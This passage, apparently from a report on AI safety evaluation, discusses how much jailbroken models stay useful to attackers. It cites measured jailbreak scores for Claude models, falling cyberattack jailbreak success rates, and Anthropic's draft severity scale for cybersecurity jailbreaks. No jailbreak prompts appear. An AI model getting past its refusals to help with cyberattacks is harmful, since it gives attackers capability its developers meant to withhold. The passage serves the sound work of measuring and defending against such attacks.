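Zhu and colleagues' results suggest how large the effect of quality might be. The average jailbroken score rose from 40.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 76.5% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, a factor of about 1.9. In proportional terms, about half of this rise came from the smaller jailbreak tax and half from Opus 4.6's higher scores without a jailbreak. The jailbreak success rate would have to fall by almost half to keep the expected number of correct answers the same.

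Safety training can achieve more than that. The share of cyberattack jailbreaks that got past refusals fell almost fivefold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. But a developer that reports only a falling success rate leaves out how well the model performs once jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety arguments for the most capable models not assume that a jailbreak will make the model much less useful.

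Anthropic's draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks takes into account the quality of the model's answers. Anthropic rates each jailbreak by how much more it lets attackers do than their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can use it and how easily they can find it. The first rating falls if an expert has to separate the good answers from the bad. A jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new goes in the lowest category, however often it works. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to find a famous software flaw would have counted as serious in 2021, before anyone knew about the flaw, but would go in the lowest category now that every security scanner detects it.
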